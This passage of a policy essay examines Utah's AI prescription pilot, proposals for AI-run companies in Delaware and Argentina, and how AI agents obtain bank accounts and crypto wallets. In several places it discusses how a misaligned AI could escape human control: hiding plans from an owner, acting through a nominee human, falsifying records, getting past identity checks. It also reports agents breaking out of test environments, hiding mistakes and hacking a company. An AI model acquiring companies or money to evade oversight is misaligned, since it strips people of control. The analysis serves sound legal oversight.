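The figures come from a small number of cases reviewed by Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation. In a letter to the licensing board's chair, the American College of Physicians argues that agreement between doctors and the AI does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. A doctor and a program working from the same questionnaire could agree and both miss a symptom that the patient never mentioned. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and happens to mention a headache or a rash, which the doctor then has to investigate.

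Such conversations may not take place now. Doctronic's proposal points out that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. When they do, a program that asks eight sets of questions may well be more thorough than the doctor it replaces. The case for keeping the doctor is much stronger when a renewal still involves an appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers whether the AI should have to see the patient's existing health record, and the state's slides list better access to records among the changes to the pilot.

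### Who could stop it

Smith told AP that he and his colleagues on the licensing board learned of the programme from the news. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme. AP dates the letter to March, but the state's reply dates it to 20 April 2026.

The heads of Utah's licensing division and AI office replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the pilot before launch. They offered to share data with the board and consult it on future proposals. They also reminded members that the board is advisory and should hold such discussions in public meetings.

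The doctors' view of who may prescribe therefore had no legal force once the state created an office that could waive the rule. That office can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason. Its director can also amend the review schedule in writing after consulting the licensing division, so one official could end or extend the doctors' prior approval by letter.

Utah cannot waive the federal government's powers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and some experts told AP that Doctronic's AI falls under its authority. The company would not tell AP whether it had asked the agency for permission. The FDA has indicated that it will mostly leave the field alone under the present administration, but a later one could reverse that policy.

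Utah went further on 5 October 2026, when it announced three more pilots. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the programme will use evaluators from outside the companies. August AI will handle renewals, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. Nolla Health will let its AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams based on photographs of the patient's face.

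Nolla's agreement sets a numerical test for each reduction in human review. According to Holland & Knight, the AI's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the AI must catch every case in which a patient should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have failed the 95% requirement. The comparison is rough because acne drugs and blood thinners carry different risks, but it would be odd for the state to accept a lower rate for the more dangerous drugs.

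Doctronic's first twelve months under the agreement ended on 24 October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Without an extension, Doctronic's doctors would have to authorise renewals as ordinary prescribers, which would change little if they were already approving every renewal.

### What moved, and how fast

A signature can show who someone is, record a judgment or make someone liable, and the two waivers treated these functions differently. New York's order let notaries check identity on a screen instead of in person. The notary still judged whether the signer was willing, and was still liable for doing the job badly. In Utah, a verification company checks the patient's identity, and Doctronic and its insurer take on much of the liability. If the pilot reaches its second phase, the AI will judge whether the drug is still right, and the doctor will contribute only a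 name to most renewals.

This probably explains much of the difference in speed. New York issued its order twelve days after declaring an emergency. Utah's AI office opened in July 2024, according to Government Technology, and signed the Doctronic agreement about fifteen months later. The first renewals followed in December 2025, and ten months later a doctor was still approving each one. Utah has to find out whether software can do a doctor's job, whereas nobody in March 2020 had to establish that a notary could recognise a face on a screen, at least well enough for an emergency. Collecting the cases Utah needs takes time, however quickly officials can sign.

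Once the trial has produced its evidence, only a short legal step remains. Other states may not need to repeat the trial. AP reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services outright. Many of these bills are based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours the technology. A licence would be much harder to withdraw than Utah's agreement, which expires unless officials renew it.

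Restoring the human step also requires people to perform it. When New York's order lapsed in 2021, the state still had notaries whose offices clients could return to. Utah may not have enough doctors to do the same. At the October announcement, Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, one of the state's large hospital groups, said he expected up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). He presented AI as a bridge to a new model of care. If Utah relies on AI to fill the gap, a future director could still cancel an agreement in a day, but patients whose prescriptions the AI had renewed would then face a shortage of doctors.

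## Companies run by software under existing law and under the Delaware and Argentine bills

Andon Labs could dismiss Mona at any time, because the café belonged to a company that Mona did not control. An AI system that controlled its own company would be much harder to remove. A company is a legal person, so the system could own a building, sign a supply contract and sue a customer who failed to pay, all in the company's name. It would have most of the benefits of legal personhood without any legislature having to declare software a person.

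Companies normally have human owners, even if only through a long chain of other companies, and those owners can dismiss whoever runs them. Whether software could hold a company for itself depends on whether the law requires human owners.

### An LLC with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that the owners of a company run by software could leave it. His argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), a US business entity whose owners are called "members" and whose internal rules come largely from a private operating agreement. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, Bayern (2019) imagines a founder who sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder transfers the program and its computers to the company and then resigns. If the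 company survives the resignation, the agreement still binds it to the program's decisions, and nobody inside the company can overrule them.

The program could be simple. Bayern mentions a broker for cloud computing and an escrow agent, which holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. The company would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. He suggests that the founder could put a lawyer on retainer at the start, with power only to defend the company. So even a company with no human inside it would sometimes need an outside lawyer. Regulators could still act against it or try to have it dissolved.

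Most of this is ordinary company law. Any LLC can own computers and software, and single-owner LLCs are common, although lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a dubious loophole. Work by another law professor, Lauren Scholz, suggests that a contract deferring to an algorithm might be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements, and that a founder could make the contract as precise as necessary.

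The main dispute is about the resignation. LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, ninety days in a uniform act that many states have copied. Bayern's argument works only if the operating agreement can override this rule. If a court treated the rule as mandatory, the company would dissolve about three months after the resignation.

Bayern also describes a version that avoids the question, in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company's member is then the other company, which follows a program. A similar problem arose long ago with corporations. A board that could vote its own company's shares through a subsidiary could keep itself in office indefinitely, so Delaware's corporation statute denies those shares a vote. According to Bayern, the typical LLC statute has no such rule.

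Human members could even remain, under voting rules so strict that in practice they could never agree to overrule the program. Small companies deadlock by accident often enough that a deliberate deadlock would not look strange. An investigator who asked for the members' names would get the names of real people, none of whom could direct the company.

### Whether courts or legislatures would stop it

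Matthew Scherer doubts that judges would tolerate memberless LLCs. In Bayern's summary of his objection, such a company may comply with the wording of some statutes, but it so plainly defeats their purpose that courts would stop it, as they stop other abuses of legal technicalities.

Bayern answers that judges would struggle to say where the abuse begins. Many ordinary companies let software set prices or place orders, and many LLCs have owners who have not thought about them for years. Somebody would also have to bring a case, and few people would have a reason to bring one against a company that pays its suppliers and its taxes.

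Bayern's other answer is that acceptance by one state would be enough. American states generally leave a company's internal affairs, including who its members are and how it makes decisions, to the law of the state where it was organised. Bayern thinks that if the courts of one state accepted memberless LLCs, other states would almost certainly recognise them.

That possibility alarmed the law professor Lynn LoPucki, who largely accepted Bayern's reading of the statutes. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he warned that competition between states for company charters would make limits on algorithmic control almost impossible to enforce. States earn fees from the companies they register, and a company can move its registration with some paperwork. A state that banned algorithmic control would lose the fees, while the companies carried on under another state's law. He also wrote that American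 states generally do not know who controls the companies they charter, so they could not tell which ones to ban. Bayern quotes LoPucki's view that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the argument's premises.

Bayern puts off discussing the dangers and concedes that legislatures could repeal the statutes he relies on. LoPucki argues that they have a financial reason not to.

No court is known to have ruled on an LLC with no members and a program in charge. Until one does, a bank that lends to such a company risks learning later that its borrower had dissolved ninety days after the founder left. That uncertainty would deter a lawful business more than it would deter a misaligned AI that needed the company for only a few months.

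### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may settle part of the question by statute. In July 2026 its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay proposed a legal entity called the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). Nay founded Norm Ai, which encodes laws and regulations into AI systems. Their announcement, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), cites a 2023 essay in which Nay argued that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. They think a ban would fail, and want to give such companies a recognised legal form so that people harmed by one have a defined entity to claim against.

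The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would allow AICs only inside a regulatory sandbox. An AI agent would be the manager, running the business and serving as the company's legal agent, a role existing law does not allow software to hold. The AIC would have exactly one member. If the manager stopped working, the member would have to run the business itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days.

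Under the sandbox half of the draft, only entities organised in Delaware can apply, and individuals do not count as entities. The applicant must become the member, so every AIC in the trial would belong to another company or similar body. The company-law half allows the member to be a person or an entity, which is how press accounts describe it, but the sandbox half takes precedence.

The draft blocks both of Bayern's arrangements for AICs. An AIC with no member dissolves, the operating agreement cannot change that rule, and one AIC cannot own another. But an ordinary LLC can own an AIC, and the draft does not require that LLC to have a human owner. The draft does not change Delaware's existing LLC law, so an LLC of the kind Bayern describes might in theory apply for an AIC, although the officials reading the application would presumably want to know who controlled the LLC.

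The draft would at least require the applicant to name an individual, defined as "a living human being", as its point of contact. The AIC must also tell its registered agent, the local firm that receives legal papers for a company, who the "member representative" is. The registered agent must have a person generally present in its office during business hours and must serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, which would make it hard to set up an agent just for AICs.

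The member also controls access to the courts. Spotlight Delaware reports that the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, said AI agents could file lawsuits. But under the June text, only the member can start a case, although the AIC can sue in its own name. An AI manager whose customer refused to pay would therefore have to ask the member to sue.

The manager must document every action in a signed record, and an electronic symbol attached by the software counts as a signature. The owner must keep the records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial ends and hand them over if the state asks. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes stricter controls, under which the agent would need built-in limits on its authority and would have to check each action against them before proceeding.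 Neither requirement appears in the June draft, although the officials running the sandbox could impose such conditions when they approve an application.

### Capital and the owner's protection

An AIC must have enough money to meet its debts and carry on its business. The draft turns part of this into arithmetic. If A is the company's total assets, L its liabilities, C its cash and near-cash, and M a minimum set by the Secretary of State, then the company needs

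A > L + M and C ≥ M.

If the minimum were $250,000, an AIC with $100,000 of liabilities would need more than $350,000 of assets, including at least $250,000 in cash or securities it could quickly sell.

In return, the owner gets a stronger liability shield than the owner of an ordinary LLC has. Creditors of an ordinary LLC can sometimes hold its owner liable by showing that the company was merely the owner's instrument or acted as the owner's agent. The draft rules out both arguments if the AIC had adequate capital at the time of the act. This is the AIC's main legal advantage over an ordinary LLC with an AI manager.

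The shield does not protect an owner that used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, and the draft defines "wilful" to include cases where the owner should have known that the conduct was illegal. The owner is also liable if it let the company do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. This exception could matter a good deal with an agent that strays from its task. *‘Not putting brakes on’*, a report by the Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY, lists fraud, lawbreaking and inadequate capital as exceptions but omits this one.

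The draft is less clear about whether the owner must pay for an expensive accident. Suppose the AIC in the example sends a faulty software update to a chain of clinics and causes $5 million of damage. It had adequate capital when it sent the update, so the shield appears to protect the owner. But the draft also obliges the owner to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. Once the company owes $5 million, it is far below the minimum, so on a literal reading the clinics could make the owner pay. A court would probably resist that reading because it would leave the owner with little protection.

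### Disclosure, shutdown and time limits

Before dealing with anyone, an AIC must disclose its owner, its liability shield, when the test will end and how to complain, and must state that Delaware does not endorse it. Its customers and suppliers must be entities, so it could not sell directly to the public. But a stranger whom the agent harmed, such as a business whose network it broke into, would have had no warning and no chance to refuse the risk.

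The Secretary of State, or someone she appoints, could suspend an AIC immediately and order its dissolution. She would need reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was breaking the law, straying outside the approved test or acting against the interests of the state or its residents. The owner could appeal to the sandbox committee, which has ten voting members and which the Secretary chairs. The draft excludes further review under the state's administrative procedure law. Applicants would also have to swear that they have the technical ability to switch off the agent.

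That gives officials a strong power to restore human control, if the owner's oath is true. A dissolution order ends the company's authority to do business, but it does not stop a copy of the program from running on a server elsewhere.

Banking is the only business the draft excludes. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering financial services, a much wider category, but members of the subcommittee that produced the draft have said they hope to admit financial technology.

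Reports differ on the time limits because the draft has several. The sandbox lasts 30 months and can start up to six months after enactment. The Act expires 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it. Each test may run for up to 24 months, so only companies registered in the sandbox's first six months could use their full time before it closed. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that organisations can apply throughout the 30 months, but the draft lets the committee set an earlier deadline.

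### Who answers for the harm

Law professors have objected mainly to the liability shield. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that Delaware had no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies could do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC a solution in search of a problem and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an "overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

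Patibanda-Sanchez answers that Delaware is trying to define who is liable, a defence that has some merit. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, argues that law cannot work on AI agents unless it can identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm and make sure that money is available. An AIC would provide a named debtor, a record of its actions and a minimum amount of cash, whereas an anonymous program with a cryptocurrency wallet might provide none of these.

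Many legal claims depend on proving what somebody knew or intended, which is difficult if no person made the decision. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it has stored or could derive from its training, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. If an AIC sold a pump that its own test data showed to be faulty, the buyer would not have to prove that an engineer had read the data.

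According to Fasken, critics of the proposal raise a harder objection, that lawsuits are only part of what keeps companies honest. Fear of prison, professional disgrace or a guilty conscience may stop a director from approving a fraud. An AIC has no director to feel that fear, and its owner can ordinarily lose only the money it put in. Capital rules can provide some compensation for victims, but they do not replace a manager who might refuse to approve the fraud. Critics also ask whether riskier businesses should hold more capital or carry insurance, and what happens to an AIC's contracts after a shutdown. The draft partly answers the last question by requiring the owner to have a plan for continuing obligations.

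When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz chuckled and said "fair enough", adding that he did not think a company would do it. The committee could refuse such an application, and federal nuclear regulators might also object. But the draft itself would not exclude the plant, so he is relying on the good sense of applicants and officials.

Events over the summer made the records look less reliable as a safeguard. AI agents had broken out of test environments and hidden their mistakes, and in July a swarm of them hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the sandbox subcommittee, told WHYY that these were failures of technical sandboxes, sealed computing environments, while Delaware's sandbox is a supervised legal programme. He compared the first to a firewall and the second to a fire code, which nobody scraps when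 a fire gets through a wall.

He is right about the terms, but Delaware's supervisors would depend on records that the agent writes and on an off switch that the owner promises will work. An agent that could falsify its records would defeat both the legal programme and the technical one.

### Fees, rival states and a letter from Congress

More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and their taxes and fees provide over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Texas and Nevada have been changing their corporate laws to attract companies away from the state, and Fasken calls the result a crisis for Delaware.

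The proposal's origins fit LoPucki's warning fairly well. In April the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone incorporate using an AI agent and a digital currency, and predicted that the first to do it would make a lot of money. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox initiative. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission in June that a new type of entity would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In Government Technology, commission member Molly DiBianca praised the work as a way for a small state to compete.

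The sandbox would raise little revenue. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year under the draft, so 20,000 of them would add only 1% to the $2 billion. Significant revenue would have to come from a permanent law open to everyone, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said she wants to move the AIC out of the sandbox if the tests go well. Pressure to relax the capital and disclosure rules would probably come at that point, when another state could offer the same form on easier terms.

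So far the competition has not produced the loosest possible law. On Bayern's reading, a program could already run an ordinary LLC with no member, no minimum capital and no duty to reveal that it is software. The AIC is stricter on all three points, but it offers certainty and a better shield, and a lawful business might well accept supervision in return. A misaligned AI would have little reason to apply, because it could use an ordinary LLC whose human owner followed its instructions, and the draft does nothing to prevent that.

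James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He was concerned that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions", and that hidden interests might use the rules to lock out competitors. He asked for documents dating back to 1 January 2025, including "internal AI chat logs", and set a deadline of 9 November. TechRadar reports that he also demanded safety assessments and warned of possible federal legislation.

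He complained partly about secrecy, since state officials had declined to tell WHYY whether Delaware was paying Norm Ai, whose founder had helped announce the plan. Delaware Public Media later reported that the state paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September.

Meyer pointed out that the letter came just before an election and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Krista Griffith, a Democratic state representative on the subcommittee, defended the bill as a controlled trial with consumer protections rather than a permanent change to Delaware law, and said an attorney would review the AICs' logs. The June draft lets the Secretary of State's office inspect the logs and does not mention an attorney's review.

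Other Delaware politicians are less sure. In a Delaware News announcement, State Senator Stephanie Hansen had welcomed the sandbox for putting the state ahead of others, but by September the incidents with AI agents gave her "a lot of pause". Frank Burns, a Democratic representative, thinks the shield will encourage the use of riskier models. He also told Delaware Public Media that the real threat to Delaware's incorporation business would be a federal takeover of corporate law. That threat restrains LoPucki's race between states, since a company cannot escape a federal rule by moving from Delaware to Nevada.

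Comer's inquiry may not get far, because his party lost the House in November. The committee's incoming chair, the Democrat Robert Garcia, has begun by warning 13 allies of President Trump to keep their records (Sprunt, 2026, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*). In Delaware, the AI Commission still had questions about the draft at the end of October and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Lawmakers return in January 2027. The bill imposes a tax, so it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

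### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to rewrite the country's companies law. The change would be permanent, and lawyers' summaries of the bill don't mention a sandbox. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, by the Buenos Aires law firm Marval, a company could conduct its business through AI agents or other autonomous systems without any employees. Such a company would have to include the word "Automated" in its name.

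Many holding companies have no employees, so removing a company's human owners would be a larger change than removing its staff. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that under the bill from President Javier Milei's government, human shareholders would be optional and AI agents could own and operate the company. The bill would still keep a human responsible for the company's debts.

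An owner who guarantees a company's debts can normally dismiss a reckless manager or close the business before the losses grow. Someone who was liable for an automated company's debts without owning it might be unable to do either, unless the law or a private contract gave them that power. Few people would accept the role without pay, and a person with no assets might accept it for very little money. The requirement would then make a person liable for the debts without giving creditors much to collect.

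Other parts of the bill would make the change hard for officials to contain. Single-member companies could own other single-member companies, so long chains of them would be legal. Public registries and enforcement authorities could not issue resolutions that restrict the new law or add conditions to it. An Argentine registrar alarmed by automated companies would therefore have to persuade Congress to act, whereas Delaware's Secretary of State could suspend an AIC the same day.

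The bill then stalled in the Senate. On 11 August the governing party revived the committee debate despite criticism of the reforms promoted by the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*, La Nación). The bill was still in committee then, so Argentine law had not changed.

### Laws against AI personhood

Some American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. A 2022 Idaho law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah's House Bill 249, passed in 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI and a similar list of non-humans.

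These laws would stop a court from treating Mona as the owner of its café, but they do little about a company that Mona runs. The company is already a legal person, and it would own the coffee machine whether a human or a program decided to buy it. Personhood may also matter little in practice. Two years after passing its ban, Utah let Doctronic's AI help renew prescriptions without making it a legal person.

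If a Delaware AIC did business in Utah, a Utah court could probably enforce a contract its AI manager had signed without recognising AI personhood, because the contract would belong to the AIC and the software would only have concluded it, much as the hospital's stock system concluded contracts for gloves. This might be a closer case, though, because the draft treats the manager as a "person" for certain purposes and makes it the company's legal agent, so somebody could argue that enforcing the contract recognises AI personhood.

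Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, goes further and would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. The ban would cover an AI manager of the kind Delaware proposes, at least in a company organised in Ohio. It would be harder to apply to a company organised in Delaware, because Ohio courts would normally apply Delaware law to that company's management unless Ohio's legislature told them otherwise.

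The Ohio bill also would not catch a human director who approves whatever an AI system recommends. Distinguishing that director from one who reads the advice and agrees with it would require evidence of how decisions were made, which company registers do not collect. A nominee director, someone who lends their name to a company's board, could fill the seat without exercising any judgment.

### The human each design keeps

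Bayern wanted to find out whether software could act in law without acting on behalf of anyone, so his company has no human in charge. It needs only a founder for the first few days and a lawyer if somebody sues. If the program began to do harm, there would be no owner to step in, so a creditor, a regulator or a prosecutor would have to notice the problem and go to court.

Delaware's bill would require an owner with money to pay creditors and a living person whom officials and courts can contact about lawsuits and emergencies. Argentina's bill, as The Next Web describes it, would require a person only to be responsible for the debts. Ohio's bill would require a human manager so that someone remains responsible for the company's decisions, although it cannot ensure that the manager thinks about them.

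Under the Delaware General Assembly's draft, the owner has no duty to approve the agent's daily decisions, but it can read every record, alter the agent's training and dissolve the company whenever it chooses. An AI system with plans its owner would reject would have to hide them for as long as it needed the company, or persuade the owner to go along.

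## Bank accounts and payments for AI agents

A company run by software still has to pay its suppliers, and it usually needs a bank account to do so. Delaware's draft would bar AICs from the banking business, so even there an AI-run company would have to be a bank's customer. It would therefore have to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which in the United States includes naming a living person behind the company. In May 2026 a small crypto project announced that its AI agent had opened an account without human help.

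### Manfred's company

ClawBank is a project that builds tools to let AI agents form companies and hold money. According to Nijkerk (2026) in *The Protocol*, the crypto news site CoinDesk's weekly newsletter, ClawBank said its agent Manfred had set up a company on its own. Manfred had applied to the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, for an Employer Identification Number, the tax number that companies use. It also had a crypto wallet and a federally insured bank account.

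Justice Conder, the developer behind ClawBank, said in an emailed statement that, to the company's knowledge, this was the first time an AI agent had completed the formation of its own corporation. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post from Manfred's X account that reads "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent." Conder also told CoinDesk that Manfred could not yet trade, although it could already convert more than 30 cryptocurrencies into money in its account and back.

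Others added to the story as they retold it. BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post on a technology vendor's blog, says that no human signed the founding documents or typed anything into the IRS website. Another blog, Rentier Digital, writes that "Conder filled a form" but gives no sources. A later promotional text, *ClawBank and Shodai Ship the First Ricardian Contract Signed Between Agents*, claims that an agent can now own property and owe taxes as a recognised legal entity. That is wrong even if everything ClawBank said is true, because only the company would be a legal person.

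All of this evidence originates with ClawBank, which had an interest in being first. The crypto site Zipp has a page for a ClawBank token, and publicity may raise a token's price. CoinDesk's item does not name the bank, the state where Manfred formed the company or the company's owner.

An AI agent that can book a flight could probably complete the paperwork to form an LLC and get an EIN. Forming an LLC takes a short web form and a fee, and the EIN application is not much longer. It is harder to explain whose name the agent would enter on the forms.

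### The name on the form

Anyone applying for an EIN must name a "responsible party" to the IRS, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company or directs its money. Unless the applicant is a government body, this must be a human with their own taxpayer number. The IRS does not accept a nominee who merely helped form the company, and whoever signs the paper application, Form SS-4, does so under penalty of perjury.

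If ClawBank's claim is true, Manfred most likely entered the details of Conder or another person who really owned the company. That would be lawful and ordinary, since accountants and formation agents routinely file these forms for clients. It is much less likely that Manfred entered a person who neither owned nor controlled the company, which would make the application false. Manfred could not have entered itself, because it has no taxpayer number.

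The bank would also have needed a person. The federal customer identification rule requires a bank to collect a company's name, address and tax number and take reasonable steps to verify them. A separate rule on beneficial owners requires the bank to identify every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for managing it.

The second part of that rule matters most for companies run by software. If ten people each own a tenth of a company, none of them reaches 25%, but the bank must still have the name of someone in charge. An LLC with no members, of the kind Bayern describes, would have no owners to report and no person in charge to name, because its manager is a program. If the company named a human anyway, the bank would verify that person's identity, but the rule does not generally oblige it to investigate whether they really run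 the company.

Manfred's EIN and federal deposit insurance don't show that it bypassed these rules. An EIN identifies a taxpayer. Federal deposit insurance repays customers, normally up to $250,000, if their bank fails, and it covers a company's deposits regardless of who filled out the application.

ClawBank does not appear to be a bank either. Zipp describes it as a "coordination layer" that keeps regulated services separate from its own software, so some licensed institution presumably held the account and made the checks. Similarly, *Bank Skill*, a tool on the software-sharing site ClawHub, lets an agent check balances and send money through the payments company Wise, but the agent first needs an access token from a Wise account that somebody has already opened.

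The evidence so far supports the claim that software completed forms for a company, but not that the company had no human on file. ClawBank could settle most of that question by publishing the company's state filing, its IRS application and the bank's customer record, with private numbers blacked out.

### Meow and the human owner

Meow, a San Francisco start-up, offers a similar service and is more open about where a human is needed. Its April announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), lists "complete KYC" among the things an agent can do. Another Meow page, *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible*, explains that the agent does this by starting the application, verifying its email address and then sending the identity check to a human beneficial owner. Once the owner passes, the agent receives a key that lets it use the account within set limits.

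These are a company's descriptions of its own product, but they fit the law better than the headlines did. The Miami Herald wrote that the "lock just came off", referring to banks' insistence on a human signature. Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* is more careful, though the venture fund is enthusiastic about the product. It notes that the legal account holder is still the human or company that passed the check, and that US banking law requires this.

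Meow adds a second human step: by default, an agent cannot move money by itself. It can ask to pay a contractor, and the owner approves the payment by text message or in a chat app. Crawford also describes switches for wires and other transfers, daily caps, and limits on each transaction, all set by the owner. This step is easier to remove than the identity check, which the law requires, because payment approval is mostly a matter of settings that the owner can presumably relax.

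In May, Meow extended the service to forming companies. According to Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company and Open Your Business Bank* (2026), an agent can now set up an LLC in any US state, open its account, issue a card and send the first invoice in a single conversation. He suggests giving each agent its own LLC and each LLC its own account, so that one failed project does not damage the others.

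The IRS issues only one employer identification number (EIN) per responsible party per day, which limits how quickly one person can set up companies for AI agents to run. One owner could still acquire 365 such companies in a year, all tied to the owner's taxpayer number, and might spend only a few minutes a day on them. If the owner lost interest, the companies would still pass the required checks even though nobody was supervising them.

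### When the name is false

Banks also rely on records that other people keep. Pape (2026), in *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings*, describes an $11 million scheme in which eight people pleaded guilty. The ring changed or invented entries in business registries, then opened accounts in the names of companies that were owed payments. About 30 institutions opened accounts for the ring. A bank that compared the application with the registry would have found a match, because the ring had written both.

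The members of that ring were people whom prosecutors could find. An article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, considers how AI could help hide a company's owner, for instance by inventing names and fabricating matching passport images. It argues that even if AI creates and controls the company, a human should still benefit in the end, though that human's part may become very remote. This assumption is sensible for fraud, but it would be wrong for a misaligned AI that gathers money for its own purposes, because the beneficial owner the bank is looking for would not exist.

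Whether an AI system could pass an identity check by itself depends partly on its skill. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are getting better at simplified versions of the checks needed to open financial accounts. A system that lacks the skill could still look for someone to pass the check on its behalf.

### The ownership register

The US government also briefly collected the names of companies' owners itself. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed at the start of 2021, required most companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected more than 30 million companies to file.

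Opponents challenged the law in court, and judges suspended and revived the deadline several times. On 2 March 2025 the Treasury announced it would stop enforcing the requirement against American companies and their owners. On 21 March, the filing deadline for most remaining companies, FinCEN issued a rule exempting every company created in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still had to report, and they did not have to name their American owners.

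FinCEN issued the rule nineteen days after the announcement, as an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. The exemption still appears to be in force. The rule did not repeal the Act, so a later Treasury could narrow the exemption with another rule, but it would then have to persuade millions of companies to supply missing information or update what they had already filed.

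Banks kept asking companies for their beneficial owners because a separate regulation requires it. The Act required companies to tell the government who owned them, while the rule for banks, which took effect in 2018, requires a bank to find out for itself when a company becomes a customer. Banks also ask because they want to know who will repay a loan and could face heavy penalties for handling criminals' money.

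This gives the check only limited protection, because FinCEN also administers the banks' rule and the Act required the Treasury to revise that rule. FinCEN, which exempted domestic companies from reporting, could therefore also reduce what banks have to ask. That would probably meet more resistance than the exemption did, because banks have already built the procedures and police forces use the records.

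### From the account to the merchant

Once an account is open, payments require very little human involvement. Suppose the AI manager of a bakery orders $300 of flour and pays with the company's card. The mill's website passes the card details to the mill's payment processor, which sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the available funds and the spending limit, looks for signs of fraud, and replies within seconds. If the bank approves the payment, the mill can ship the flour before it receives any money.

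The money moves at settlement, usually a day or two later, when the bakery's bank pays the mill's bank through the network. The mill gets its $300 minus a fee. If the flour never arrives, the bakery can dispute the charge and may get the money back.

The agent could also order a bank transfer. Most American business transfers go through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), which handles payments in batches. A wire transfer is faster and much harder to reverse, which may be why Meow has separate switches for wires and ACH.

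No one has to look at a $300 payment between a bakery and a mill. But both businesses must identify themselves to open their accounts, and any bank in between can refuse the transaction. Humans are therefore needed mainly when the accounts are opened.

Many fintech companies divide this work between two firms. Increase's *Bank Account Agreement* states that Increase provides the software, a bank provides the account, and Increase is not itself a chartered bank. The agreement of one partner, the Nebraska bank Core Bank (2026), covers the account's owner and anyone else with authority to withdraw money or control the account. An agent with an access key does much the same things as such a person, but the customer who gave it the key presumably bears the agreement's duties.

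According to Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, JPMorgan and some other large American banks restrict AI agents' access to consumers' accounts, while smaller banks are expanding it. JPMorgan could reverse its policy at any time, and customers who dislike it can switch banks.

### Wallets that ask for no name

Unlike a bank account, a crypto wallet can be opened without an identity check. The software picks a long random number as a secret key and calculates a public address from it. This takes a fraction of a second and can happen offline, so an AI agent could make a thousand wallets in minutes. Anyone can send tokens to the address, and whoever holds the key can spend them.

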